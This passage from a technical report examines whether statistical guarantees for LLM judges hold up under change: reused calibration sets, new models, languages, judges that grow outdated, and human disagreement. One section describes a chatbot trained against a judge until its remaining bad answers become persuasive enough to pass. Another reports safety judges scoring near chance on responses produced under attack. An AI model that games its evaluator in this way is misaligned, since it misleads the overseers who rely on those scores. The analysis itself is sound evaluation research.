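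Other active methods apply more directly to judges. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) combines cheap and expensive ratings, using the expensive one only when it is worth the cost. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses earlier votes to choose which pair of models people compare next. The method's inference remains valid even if the model of people's preferences is wrong.

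### Saving verdicts instead of labels

Some work on evaluation budgets doesn't reduce human labelling. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) consider judges whose ratings change from one run to the next. To try to minimise the largest error in any answer's average rating, they first have the judge rate every answer several times, then use the remaining queries on the answers with the most variable ratings.

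They tested it on 1,000 answers, with GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 8B as judges. For helpfulness ratings by GPT-4.1 nano, the largest error was 0.27 points after 50,000 queries, compared with 0.29 after 100,000 queries spread equally. The savings were smaller for complexity ratings, where the corresponding errors were 0.37 and 0.32.

The theorem requires nearly 400 initial ratings per answer at these budgets, but the experiments used about 20, so the guarantee doesn't cover the reported savings. The method also estimates the judge's average rating rather than the human average, so the doctors will have just as many answers to label.

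## Does a guarantee carry over to new models, tasks and times?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the doctors label a random sample of the target data. Labels are expensive, so a company will want to reuse old ones when it updates its chatbot, adds a language or repeats an evaluation a year later. Whether a guarantee still holds depends on what has changed since the doctors graded the calibration set.

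### Three kinds of change

The prompts in the target data may differ from those in the calibration set, for example because users have started asking more about children's doses. Statisticians call this *covariate shift* if people would still give any particular answer the same label.

The mix of good and bad answers may change, which changes what a "pass" means. Suppose the chatbot improves, so that 85% of its answers are good instead of 70%, while the example judge's error rates stay the same. Then 94% of the answers the judge passes are good, compared with 87.5% before.

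The relation between the judge's score and the human label may also change for the new answers, even if the prompts and the mix stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan call this change *transport failure*. It can happen when a new chatbot's mistakes are more fluent than the old one's, or when the judge favours the new chatbot's style.

These changes often happen together, because harder questions lead to more bad answers and often to mistakes that are harder to spot. The table shows which methods still work with old labels when only one of these changes occurs.

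| Method | Different prompts | Different mix of good and bad answers | Judge treats answers differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal intervals | Only with correct weights | Only if calibrated separately for each human label | No |
| Abstention thresholds | No guarantee | No guarantee | No |
| PPI++ | Only if each verdict is right as often as before | No | No |
| Rogan-Gladen | Only if the judge's error rates stay the same | Yes | No |

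Landesberg and Narayan used 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers to test what happens when the mix of human preferences differs between the calibration set and the target set. People preferred answer A in about 51% of the target pairs, while the share in the calibration set ranged from 30% to 70%. The average bias of the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed below 0.7 points, as Lee and colleagues had predicted. Landesberg and Narayan's own method, which learns the average label for each judge score, was off by 14 points when the calibration share was 30% or 70%. But when the shares matched, its typical error was 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen.

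### Reusing one calibration set for two models

Reuse is most tempting when a company compares a new model with an old one. The doctors have already labelled the old chatbot's answers, so the company measures the judge's error rates on those and applies them to both. The judge's specificity then cancels out of the Rogan-Gladen correction, which leaves a simple formula:

estimated gap = (raw pass rate of A − raw pass rate of B) / J

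Fiedler shows that any method that infers the true gap from the raw one must divide by J, because the judge shrinks the true gap by a factor of J. If a company uses one model's labels to correct another model's score, even PPI++ is unbiased only when λ is 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan-Gladen.

The division also magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two models. If the company applies error rates measured on B to A, the bias in A's estimated pass rate is:

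bias = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

Here θ is A's true pass rate, each difference is the judge's rate on A minus its rate on B, and J is the value measured on B. The part in square brackets is the gap between A's raw score and the score predicted from the judge's error rates on B. In the earlier example, where the judge's specificity fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on a new chatbot, this gap was 6 points and the bias was 10 points. With a J of 0.2, the same gap would cause a bias of 30 points. Grading more answers or labelling more of B's answers doesn't reduce this bias.

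Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points. In one set of simulations, J was 0.3 for the first model and rose from 0.3 to 0.6 for the second. The bias of the shared correction grew steadily as the difference in J increased. When the difference reached 0.3, the correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to 95% coverage. Separate labels also removed most of the bias from Rogan-Gladen, but its intervals were much wider.

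These simulations are a fairly mild test because they raise sensitivity and specificity together, which makes the two terms in the formula partly cancel. With real judges, the terms may not cancel.

### The comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler's study of MMLU-Pro shows how bad the problem can get. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the benchmark's questions. A judge then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key supplied the labels, and a random third of the questions formed the calibration set. The shared correction used only the labels for Qwen's responses, as if Qwen were the established model and Gemma the new one.

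The table shows the results for the judge Mistral Large, in percentage points. A positive number means that Gemma is better.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels (twice as many) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
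| PPI++, separate labels (same total) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was nearly 5 points better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The raw scores also wrongly put Gemma behind, and the correction made the error much larger.

The main cause was a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 75% of Gemma's, and its specificity was poor for both models (0.40 and 0.35). With these figures, the formula gives a bias of about −46 points for Gemma, which explains most of the error in Gemma's corrected pass rate (24%, compared with a true rate of 77%). A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made the same kind of mistake, and its shared correction put Gemma 3 about 22 points behind.

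In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by 10 points, and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler blames the poor judge. An unlucky split of the questions seems a more likely cause, because PPI++ with a random calibration set has little bias however bad the judge is. All the biology results use the same split, so the second judge's similar overestimate is not independent evidence.

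The gap between two models' raw scores can also be right by accident. In law, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although only 33% and 31% were correct. The raw gap of 2.5 points almost matched the true gap of 2.6 because both pass rates were too high by about 39 points.

### Checking J for each model

Fiedler proposes two checks before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. J should be large enough for each model, and the difference in J between the models should be close to zero, with confidence intervals reported for both. In biology, the checks would have given a clear warning, since the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13.

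They are less reliable when the difference is small. In maths, the interval for the difference in J (−0.25 to 0.02) included zero, but the shared correction still showed a lead for Qwen that didn't exist. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary for sharing a calibration set, but not sufficient.

J can even be the same for both models when the bias is severe. If the judge is more lenient with A, its sensitivity is higher on A's answers and its specificity is lower. These differences cancel in J but add up in the bias. Something close to this happened in engineering, where Mistral Large passed a larger share of Gemma's answers than of Qwen's, among both good and bad answers. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 21 points when the true lead was about one. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately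 would have revealed the problem, because the interval for the difference in specificity was well below zero. It would also have caught the difference in sensitivity in maths.

These checks require labels for both models, which is the work that sharing was meant to avoid. Suppose the doctors label 200 answers from each of two chatbots, and the example judge has its usual error rates on both. The 95% margin for the difference in J is then about 0.18, and reducing it to 0.05 would take around 2,500 labels per chatbot. But with just 200 labels for the new chatbot, the company could use PPI++ directly and get a margin of 5.1 points. The checks make more sense if a company can do them once and then use the same judge on many similar models. Fiedler suggests this too, although any new model could still be an exception.

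### Testing for transport failure

Landesberg and Narayan propose a cheaper test in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. The test checks only whether the old relation between scores and labels still gives the right average for a new model.

1. Use the old labels to learn what each judge score means. For the medical chatbot, a "pass" predicts an 87.5% chance that the answer is good, and a "reject" predicts 25%.
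2. Have the doctors label a small random sample of the new chatbot's answers. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200.
3. Subtract the prediction from the label for each answer, and average the differences.
4. If the average is clearly different from zero, learn the relation again from the new chatbot's labels, or don't report an absolute score for it.

They applied the test in the experiment described earlier, in which GPT-4.1 nano judged answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. A larger model, a version with a different system prompt and a rerun of the original model all passed. The deliberately unhelpful version failed, with an average difference of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The failure affected its score but not its rank, because its true score was so low that it still came last. In a separate experiment on programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own solutions by 6.5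 points on average.

The unhelpful version is an easy case. With 100 labels, the test for the medical chatbot has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so it would detect a 10-point bias about 80% of the time and often miss smaller ones. Even with 200 labels, a bias would have to be about 7 points to be detected that often. A pass is therefore weak evidence if the company wants to distinguish models only a few points apart. Landesberg and Narayan also note that a model can pass because opposite errors in different groups cancel out.

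A company that has collected these labels can add the average difference to the new chatbot's predicted score whether the test passes or fails. This correction is a form of PPI, and it is valid even if the old relation no longer holds. With 100 labels, the margin is about 7 points. Landesberg and Narayan mention such a correction but prefer to withhold the score after a failed test, because the correction fixes only the average.

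### How judges age

An old calibration set can also become misleading because the models being graded improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied judges trained specifically for grading. They divided nine models into an older group, which solved 17–26% of a set of hard maths problems at the first attempt, and a newer group, which solved 42–50%. They then trained three models as judges, using three training methods for each. Each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model.

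All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers. Retraining on newer answers improved every judge, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The largest gains came from direct preference optimisation, which trains a judge on both right and wrong verdicts.

One possible explanation is that stronger models make subtler mistakes. Unfamiliarity seems to matter too. With one exception, judges trained on newer answers did worse on older answers than on newer ones. These judges still did about as well on older answers as the judges they replaced, so updating a judge loses little performance on them. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers also worked well for two of the three models.

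Singh and colleagues found that nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, even when all the answers were new. A calibration set that reuses training questions will therefore make a judge look more accurate than it is. The study tested only models trained specifically as judges, so it is unclear how quickly general-purpose judges become outdated.

The problem is much easier to fix when the judge itself changes, for example because a provider updates the model behind an API. Fiedler points out that if the chatbot hasn't changed, the company can run the new judge on the old calibration set without asking the doctors for more labels.

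### Languages and safety tests

A judge can lose its calibration when the language changes, even if it still picks the better of two answers. In *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues found large, systematic differences between the scores judges give in different languages, so a single pass mark led to very different acceptance rates across languages. Developers usually check these judges by how often they pick the better answer in a pair, which can't reveal the problem if both answers are in the same language.

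The largest drop in accuracy comes from safety testing. Safety judges usually agree closely with people on the data that developers use to validate them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four of these judges on 2,746 responses from other models under attack. People had labelled the responses, and half were harmful. The judges were right on only 51–59% of them overall. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the responses. In one setting, the same judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

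These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. But the flagged responses largely determine how successful an attack appears to be, and high agreement on ordinary data is weak evidence that judges are accurate on them. Adding more judges may not help, because on some types of request the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

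### Giving more weight to typical items

If only the prompts have changed, a company can repair a conformal interval by giving more weight to calibration items that are typical of the target data:

weight = how common such items are in the target data / how common they are in the calibration set

The ordinary method takes the 90th smallest of 99 errors. The weighted method adds up the errors' weights, starting with the smallest error, and takes the error at which the sum reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new item, whose error is unknown. If that item is so unusual that it has more than 10% of the total weight, the interval covers the whole scale.

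Suppose 5% of the company's 200 calibration answers are in Welsh, but half of the target answers are. Each Welsh answer gets a weight of 10 and each English one a weight of about 0.53. The interval now has the right coverage overall, but it depends heavily on just ten Welsh answers. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

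Here it is 38, so the 200 labels are worth about as much as 38 from the target data.

The weights for ordinary text are unknown, so researchers estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration items from target items. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an item an 80% chance of coming from the target data, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This is difficult with long texts, because a good classifier can identify a new chatbot's answers by their phrasing and layout. It may assign a 99.9% probability to the correct source for almost every answer. The few calibration answers that resemble the new ones then get a weight of 999, and the rest get almost none. Most of the differences the classifier detects may be unrelated to the judge's errors.

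Landesberg and Narayan ran into a similar problem when they estimated a new model's score by reweighting an old model's answers. They weighted each answer by how much more likely the new model was to write it than the old one. This ratio multiplies with every word, so if the new model is 10% more likely to choose each of 200 words, the weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or nearly 200 million. For the three configurations that really differed from the original, the effective sample size was less than 1% of the answers, or about 20 to 35 out of 4,961. A technique for evening out the weights raised it above 80%, but the rankings were still no better than chance, because the old model had rarely written the kind of answer the new one typically gives. Having the new model write fresh answers worked far better.

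Several groups are trying to make the weights more stable. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues study the problem for data with many features in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reweight calibration items for language models in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. Wang and Goel (2026) cap the largest weights in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*. This prevents a few items from dominating, but the weighted calibration set no longer matches the target data exactly. *CoFact*, a method for checking the facts in a model's output, keeps updating the weights as the target data change.

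### Matching on the causes of a judge's errors

*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (2026) proposes matching the two datasets on much less information. Its method, Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI), computes the weights from a small "judgment state" for each item. The state is meant to explain the judge's errors and might record details such as the judge's rating and whether the answer contains a calculation. Two answers in very different styles can then have the same state, so the weights stay moderate. The paper reports that RoWCI's coverage was closer to the target than other methods' when the evaluated model, the way it responded or the topic changed.

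The guarantee now depends on the state including everything relevant. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026), which uses RoWCI to train models, spells out the assumption that, for any given state, the human labels have about the same distribution in both datasets. If the new chatbot's calculations look just as tidy but are more often wrong, the assumption fails and the intervals can miss the true value too often.

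Any choice of summary involves a trade-off between reducing transport failure and finding enough matches. If a company matched items on their full text, transport failure would almost disappear, since the doctors would give the same text the same label whichever chatbot wrote it, but the company would find hardly any matches. If it matched on a short summary, it would find plenty of matches but would have to assume that nothing left out of the summary affects the judge's errors. It can't check this assumption without labels from the target data.

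Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, reweight for the change in the items, then widen the sets enough to allow for a limited change in the relation between items and labels. In the simplest version, a company that thinks this second change affects at most 3% of labels would aim for 93% coverage to guarantee 90%. The guarantee depends on the 3% limit, which the company has to estimate using its own judgment.

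### Abstaining on unfamiliar items

The judge can also abstain when an item looks unlike anything in the calibration set. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SHIFT-JEV* with small models that choose from a list of options. The tasks were mostly classification and general knowledge rather than grading, but the problem is the same. They set the abstention threshold with fixed sequence testing, aiming for a 90% probability that the error rate among accepted items would be at most 10%.

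When the data changed, their method exceeded the 10% limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. A threshold based only on the model's highest probability did so in 5 to 15, and conformal sets in 9 to 14. If the guarantee had still applied, about 3 failures in 27 would have been acceptable, so their method came close to meeting it. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes the system has not seen before.

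The improvement came mainly from combining several signs of uncertainty and choosing the threshold on varied data. Applying a stricter threshold to unfamiliar items changed the results very little. Saeed and colleagues had also tried using an item's distance from familiar data as a sign of error, but it worked for some changes and failed for others. Some unfamiliar items were easy, while some questions that resembled the calibration data got confident wrong answers. A judge that abstains on unfamiliar inputs can therefore still make mistakes on inputs that look familiar.

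### Training or selecting a model against a judge

The changes discussed so far are accidental. But when a developer uses a judge to choose or train a model, the process selects for answers that the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose the company has 20 versions of its chatbot, each with a true pass rate of 70%. The example judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for all of them, but its specificity varies with their style, with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the company picks the version with the highest raw score, that score will be about 5.6 points too high on average, even with unlimited verdicts. The usual correction, with a J of 0.6, increases the error to about 9 points, so the winner appears to have a pass rate of about 79%. The error arises because the judge's specificity for the selected version is only about 0.51 on average. Landesberg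 and Narayan also warn about this "winner's curse" when a team compares many versions.

Training can have a larger effect, because it changes the answers themselves. Of the 200 answers in the earlier table, the judge passed 126 good and 18 bad ones and rejected 14 good and 42 bad ones. Suppose the company trains the chatbot until the judge passes all 42 rejected bad answers. Half of them are now good, and the other half are still wrong but more persuasive.

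| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 80.5% |
| Raw pass rate | 72% | 93% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.7 | 0 |
| Pass rate corrected with old error rates | 70% | 105% |

The chatbot has improved, but the judge now passes every bad answer that remains. The corrected rate of 105% is impossible, so the company at least knows something is wrong. With less training, the result might be a plausible 85% or 90%, and the company would have no sign of the error.

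*Range-GRPO* tries to keep intervals valid during training. It gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single score, and gives less weight to comparisons that involve wide ranges. As training changes the model, the method generates new answers at every step and recalculates the weights of the calibration items. This requires no new labels, because the labelled answers all come from the original model. The paper reports relative gains in average accuracy over the best comparable method of 5.2% on familiar tasks and 7.0% on unfamiliar ones.

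Better accuracy doesn't show that the ranges still contain the true reward as often as guaranteed. The method assumes that answers in the same judgment state are equally good before and after training. Training can break this assumption because it rewards the model for reaching high-scoring states whether or not its answers deserve them. Recalculating the weights can correct for the model reaching those states more often, but not for worse answers within them.

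### What fresh labels and sequential tests can restore

The most reliable remedy is to finish training and selection, then have the doctors label a random sample of the final model's answers. All the earlier guarantees then apply to that model on that kind of prompt. The labels have to be new, because if the company uses the same calibration set to choose among versions and to certify the winner, it has chosen the winner partly on chance features of that set.

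Between rounds of labelling, the company can monitor the judge's verdicts without collecting new labels. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of predicted labels in each window of 50 items with the usual mix, and set the alarm so that at most 5% of unchanged streams triggered it. This method detected 95–99% of the changes they made to the mix of correct labels. Detectors based on confidence or on the text missed these changes.

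However, verdicts alone aren't enough to identify the cause of a change. In the earlier example, the raw pass rate rose from 72% to 78% because the judge's specificity fell, but it would have risen just as much if the chatbot's true pass rate had improved from 70% to 80%. Telling these causes apart requires human labels.

The doctors could label a few answers each week, which would also catch the gradual drift that Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing for. But a company that runs an ordinary 5% test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changes. A *sequential test* avoids this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the company checks.

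One such test works like a series of bets. The example judge normally disagrees with the doctors on 16% of answers, and the company wants to know if this has risen to 26%. The test starts with a score of 1. Each new disagreement multiplies the score by 0.26/0.16 = 1.63, and each agreement multiplies it by 0.74/0.84 = 0.88. If the true rate is still 16% or lower, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the company raises the alarm at 20. If the rate has risen to 26%, the score takes around 90 labels on average to reach 20. A smaller rise takes longer to detect, and the company may be relying on misleading results in the meantime.

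An alarm means that the company should stop using the old calibration set, but it doesn't show whether the judge has become too lenient or too strict, or whether the mix of answers has changed. To restore the guarantee, the doctors have to label a new random sample, and the company has to recompute its thresholds and corrections from those labels. Saeed and colleagues do this for each new kind of data, setting a separate threshold each time. The guarantee then holds for that kind of data until something changes again.

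## What is guaranteed when people disagree or cannot check the answer?

Even with fresh labels, the methods described so far only relate a judge's results to a chosen human label. In the running example, an answer is good if at least two of three doctors approve it. Suppose all three doctors approve 60% of the chatbot's answers, exactly two approve another 10%, exactly one approves 10%, and none approves the remaining 20%. The true pass rate is then 70%, and the PPI++ interval runs from about 65% to 75%. With the same answers and the same doctors' opinions, the true rate would be 60% if the company required all three doctors to approve and 80% if it required at least one, and the interval contains neither figure.

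Several papers do not account for disagreement. For example, Lee and colleagues assume a single agreed label, and Badshah and colleagues leave out ties. This does little harm when people rarely disagree, but people often disagree on matters of taste.

### Matching the majority, a person or the whole split

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. One judge always picks A. Another picks A at random 60% of the time.

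| Judge | Matches the majority | Matches a random person | Distance from the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
| Picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 0 points |

The judge that always picks A matches the majority, or a randomly chosen person, more often than the random judge does, but its answers don't show that 40% of people disagree. The random judge is best if the company wants to reproduce the spread of opinion, which is Chen and colleagues' goal in training judges on the full distribution of human labels.

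Two judges can also rank differently depending on whether they are scored on matching the majority or matching a random person. Suppose people split 60–40 on 50 comparisons and 95–5 on another 50. Judge X sides with the minority on 10 of the clear comparisons and with the majority on the rest. Judge Y sides with the minority on 15 of the close comparisons and with the majority on the rest. X matches the majority more often (90% against 85%), but Y matches a random person more often (74.5% against 68.5%), because Y departs from the majority only on questions where many people share its view.

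Even a judge that always sided with the majority would match a random person on only 77.5% of these comparisons, so no judge could meet a 90% target for individual people. Jung and colleagues' guarantee covers agreement with the majority. On the Chatbot Arena pairs that their cascade decided, about 90% of people sided with the majority, so verdicts that match the majority 85% of the time would match a random user only about 78% of the time.

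### Can a judge replace a human annotator?

If people disagree with each other, no fixed agreement rate shows that a judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the judge with the annotators. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge.
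2. Do the same for the annotator who was left out.
3. Count the items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as that person does, and the items on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share of items is higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers.
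5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests. The correction (the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure) keeps the expected share of false wins among all the judge's wins at or below 5%, even though the tests rely on overlapping labels.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three doctors label 100 answers, and one is left out and compared with the judge. The judge does at least as well as that doctor on 85 answers, and the doctor does at least as well as the judge on 90. The judge is therefore 5 points behind, with a standard error of about 5 points. If the test allows a 20-point margin, the judge is three standard errors inside the limit and wins clearly, but with a 10-point margin it is only one standard error inside and doesn't win. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

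Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets that ranged from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. Two of the models couldn't process images, which left 56 combinations of model and dataset. With simple instructions, 25 of these passed, but none on MT-Bench or SummEval. Two models passed on SummEval after seeing four worked examples. These models are old, but the variation between tasks has persisted.

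Passing the test justifies using the judge in place of one more annotator from the same group, on the same kind of item, but it doesn't show that the judge is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with discrete labels, a judge that always gives the majority label gets the highest possible score. When the majority is wrong, that judge is wrong too.

Passing also doesn't show that the judge's average score is unbiased. Suppose each doctor is wrong on 10% of answers, too lenient on half of those and too strict on the other half. A judge that is too lenient on 10% of answers and never too strict would agree with the doctors about as often as another doctor would, but its raw pass rate would be 10 points too high.

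A judge can even do well by barely distinguishing between items. People gave the top score in 89% of SummEval's consistency ratings. Mistral 7B also gave mostly top scores, and was the only model to pass on consistency with simple instructions. Across all of SummEval's ratings, its scores had the weakest correlation with people's scores of the six models, at 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to rare labels in such cases.

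### Panels with different members

The original test needs the same people to label every item, which is rare when a large crowd shares the work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The new test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The measure of agreement, Krippendorff's α, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. By default, the judge may increase disagreement (1 − α) by at most 10%. For example, if α is 0.6 among people, replacing one label may lower it to no less than 0.56.

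Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed. Every judge passed on one set of restaurant reviews, while none passed on ratings of persuasiveness. Counting each judge's best prompt raised the number of passes to 95, but this gives a judge up to five chances to pass by luck. A company can avoid this problem by choosing its prompt on separate items from those used in the test.

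The correct labels for the photographs in one dataset are known, so accuracy can be checked. People were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right.

The test is less informative when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, because there was almost no agreement for it to reduce. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. In their data, agreement was 0.12 for one set of preferences between AI-generated images and 0.04 for one set of preferences between videos.

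The test can also hide a minority's view. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different opinions, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. If the company has enough labels from each group, it can run the test separately for each.

### When one person accepts two answers

A single person may also find more than one rating defensible. If a question doesn't give the patient's age, a doctor might think an answer is good for an adult but bad for a child. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. Most studies force raters to choose one option, but Guerdan and colleagues argue that raters should mark every option they consider reasonable. These options form a *response set*.

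Forced choices lose information that no number of raters can restore. Suppose half of the raters label a comment "toxic" and half label it "not toxic". Each half may think that only its own answer is reasonable, or everyone may think that both are reasonable and pick one at random. The forced choices look the same in both cases, but a website that wants to remove any comment that most people could reasonably call toxic should remove this one only in the second case. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets, the sets of answers that raters consider reasonable, can be recovered from forced choices only if the options cover every combination, for instance by including "maybe" with instructions to use it when both answers are reasonable.

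This matters for choosing a judge because models and people may break ties differently. Suppose both labels are reasonable for 30% of comments, and people always choose "not toxic" for those. Judge X identifies the same response sets as people but always chooses "toxic" when both labels fit, so its forced choices match people's only 70% of the time. Judge Y breaks ties as people do but mislabels 20% of comments because it gets their response sets wrong, so its forced choices match 80% of the time. A standard validation study would pick Y, although X is better at identifying which labels are reasonable.

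In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation with forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. Their most striking example, from a toxicity task, is less certain. Forced choices ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small second from last, while estimated response sets ranked Mistral Small first. The dataset contains only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. In an analysis of five judges on the same comments, Claude was best when the assumed share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was best when it was 30% or more. The choice of judge can therefore depend on the missing information, so the example doesn't establish which one is better.

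The remedy is fairly cheap. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set. The company still has to decide how to treat answers rated both "good" and "bad", and a safety team may reasonably decide differently from a product team.

### Repeatable scores and correct scores

A judge is *reliable* if its scores are repeatable and *valid* if they measure the intended quality. A judge that scored medical answers by word count would be perfectly reliable, because it would always give the same answer the same score, but it would not measure medical quality.

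*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that AI judges' scores varied so much between runs that, in the worst case, they were almost arbitrary.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tests three statistics from educational testing that can seem to measure a judge's quality without human labels. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points, so the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as the judge, and 180 of its responses were usable.

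One of these statistics, KR-20, is high when answers that satisfy some points on a checklist tend to satisfy the others too. Claude was wrong on 4.7% of points, but its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 a perfect judge would have scored. In simulations with that error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality. A low value may therefore mean only that the answers are about equally good.

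Another statistic, the dependability index, ranges from 0 to 1 and is easy to mistake for the chance that a pass-or-fail decision is right. Claude's decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the pass mark, but the index was only 0.52 to 0.74. Even for the correct verdicts, it was 0.54 to 0.68. The third statistic, Livingston-Lewis accuracy, was only 75% to 85% for a perfect judge, because it treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list and counts chance variation in that sample as error.

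The correct labels were much more informative. They showed that Claude was too lenient, accepting 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. Zhu recommends calculating any reliability statistic on the correct verdicts as well, to see what a perfect judge would score. Without labels, a company can still vary the wording of the judge's instructions and measure how much the verdicts change, but that tests only reliability.

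Zhu used one judge and had only 13 usable questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to other judges. The main argument, that a judge's own scores can't reveal a mistake it makes consistently, doesn't depend on those figures.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Experts can't always supply correct labels. They may be unable to follow a long technical argument, or the effects of advice may take years to appear. If a judge agrees with experts on 90% of pass-or-fail questions and the experts are right on 80%, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. At the top of that range, the judge is right and the experts are wrong whenever they disagree, yet all the methods in this report would count those disagreements as the judge's errors.

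One alternative is to compare several judges with each other. Dawid and Skene used this idea in 1979 to estimate the error rates of doctors who had assessed the same patients, without knowing the correct assessments. In the simplest version, each judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts and is equally accurate on good and bad answers, and the judges' errors are independent. If two judges have accuracies a₁ and a₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

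agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

This can be rearranged as:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Three judges give three such equations, one for each pair, with three unknown accuracies. Writing c₁₂ for 2 × agreement − 1 between judges 1 and 2, the solution for judge 1 is:

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2a₁ − 1)² is 0.64 and judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. (The equations would also hold if the accuracies were 10%, 20% and 30%, so the company has to assume that the judges are better than chance.)

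The calculation fails if the same answers tend to fool all the judges. Suppose 20% of the chatbot's answers are misleading, so that bad ones look good and good ones look bad. For any answer, each judge independently has a 95% chance of reporting how it looks. Each judge's true accuracy is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%. But any two judges agree on 90.5% of answers, so the formula gives an accuracy of 95%.

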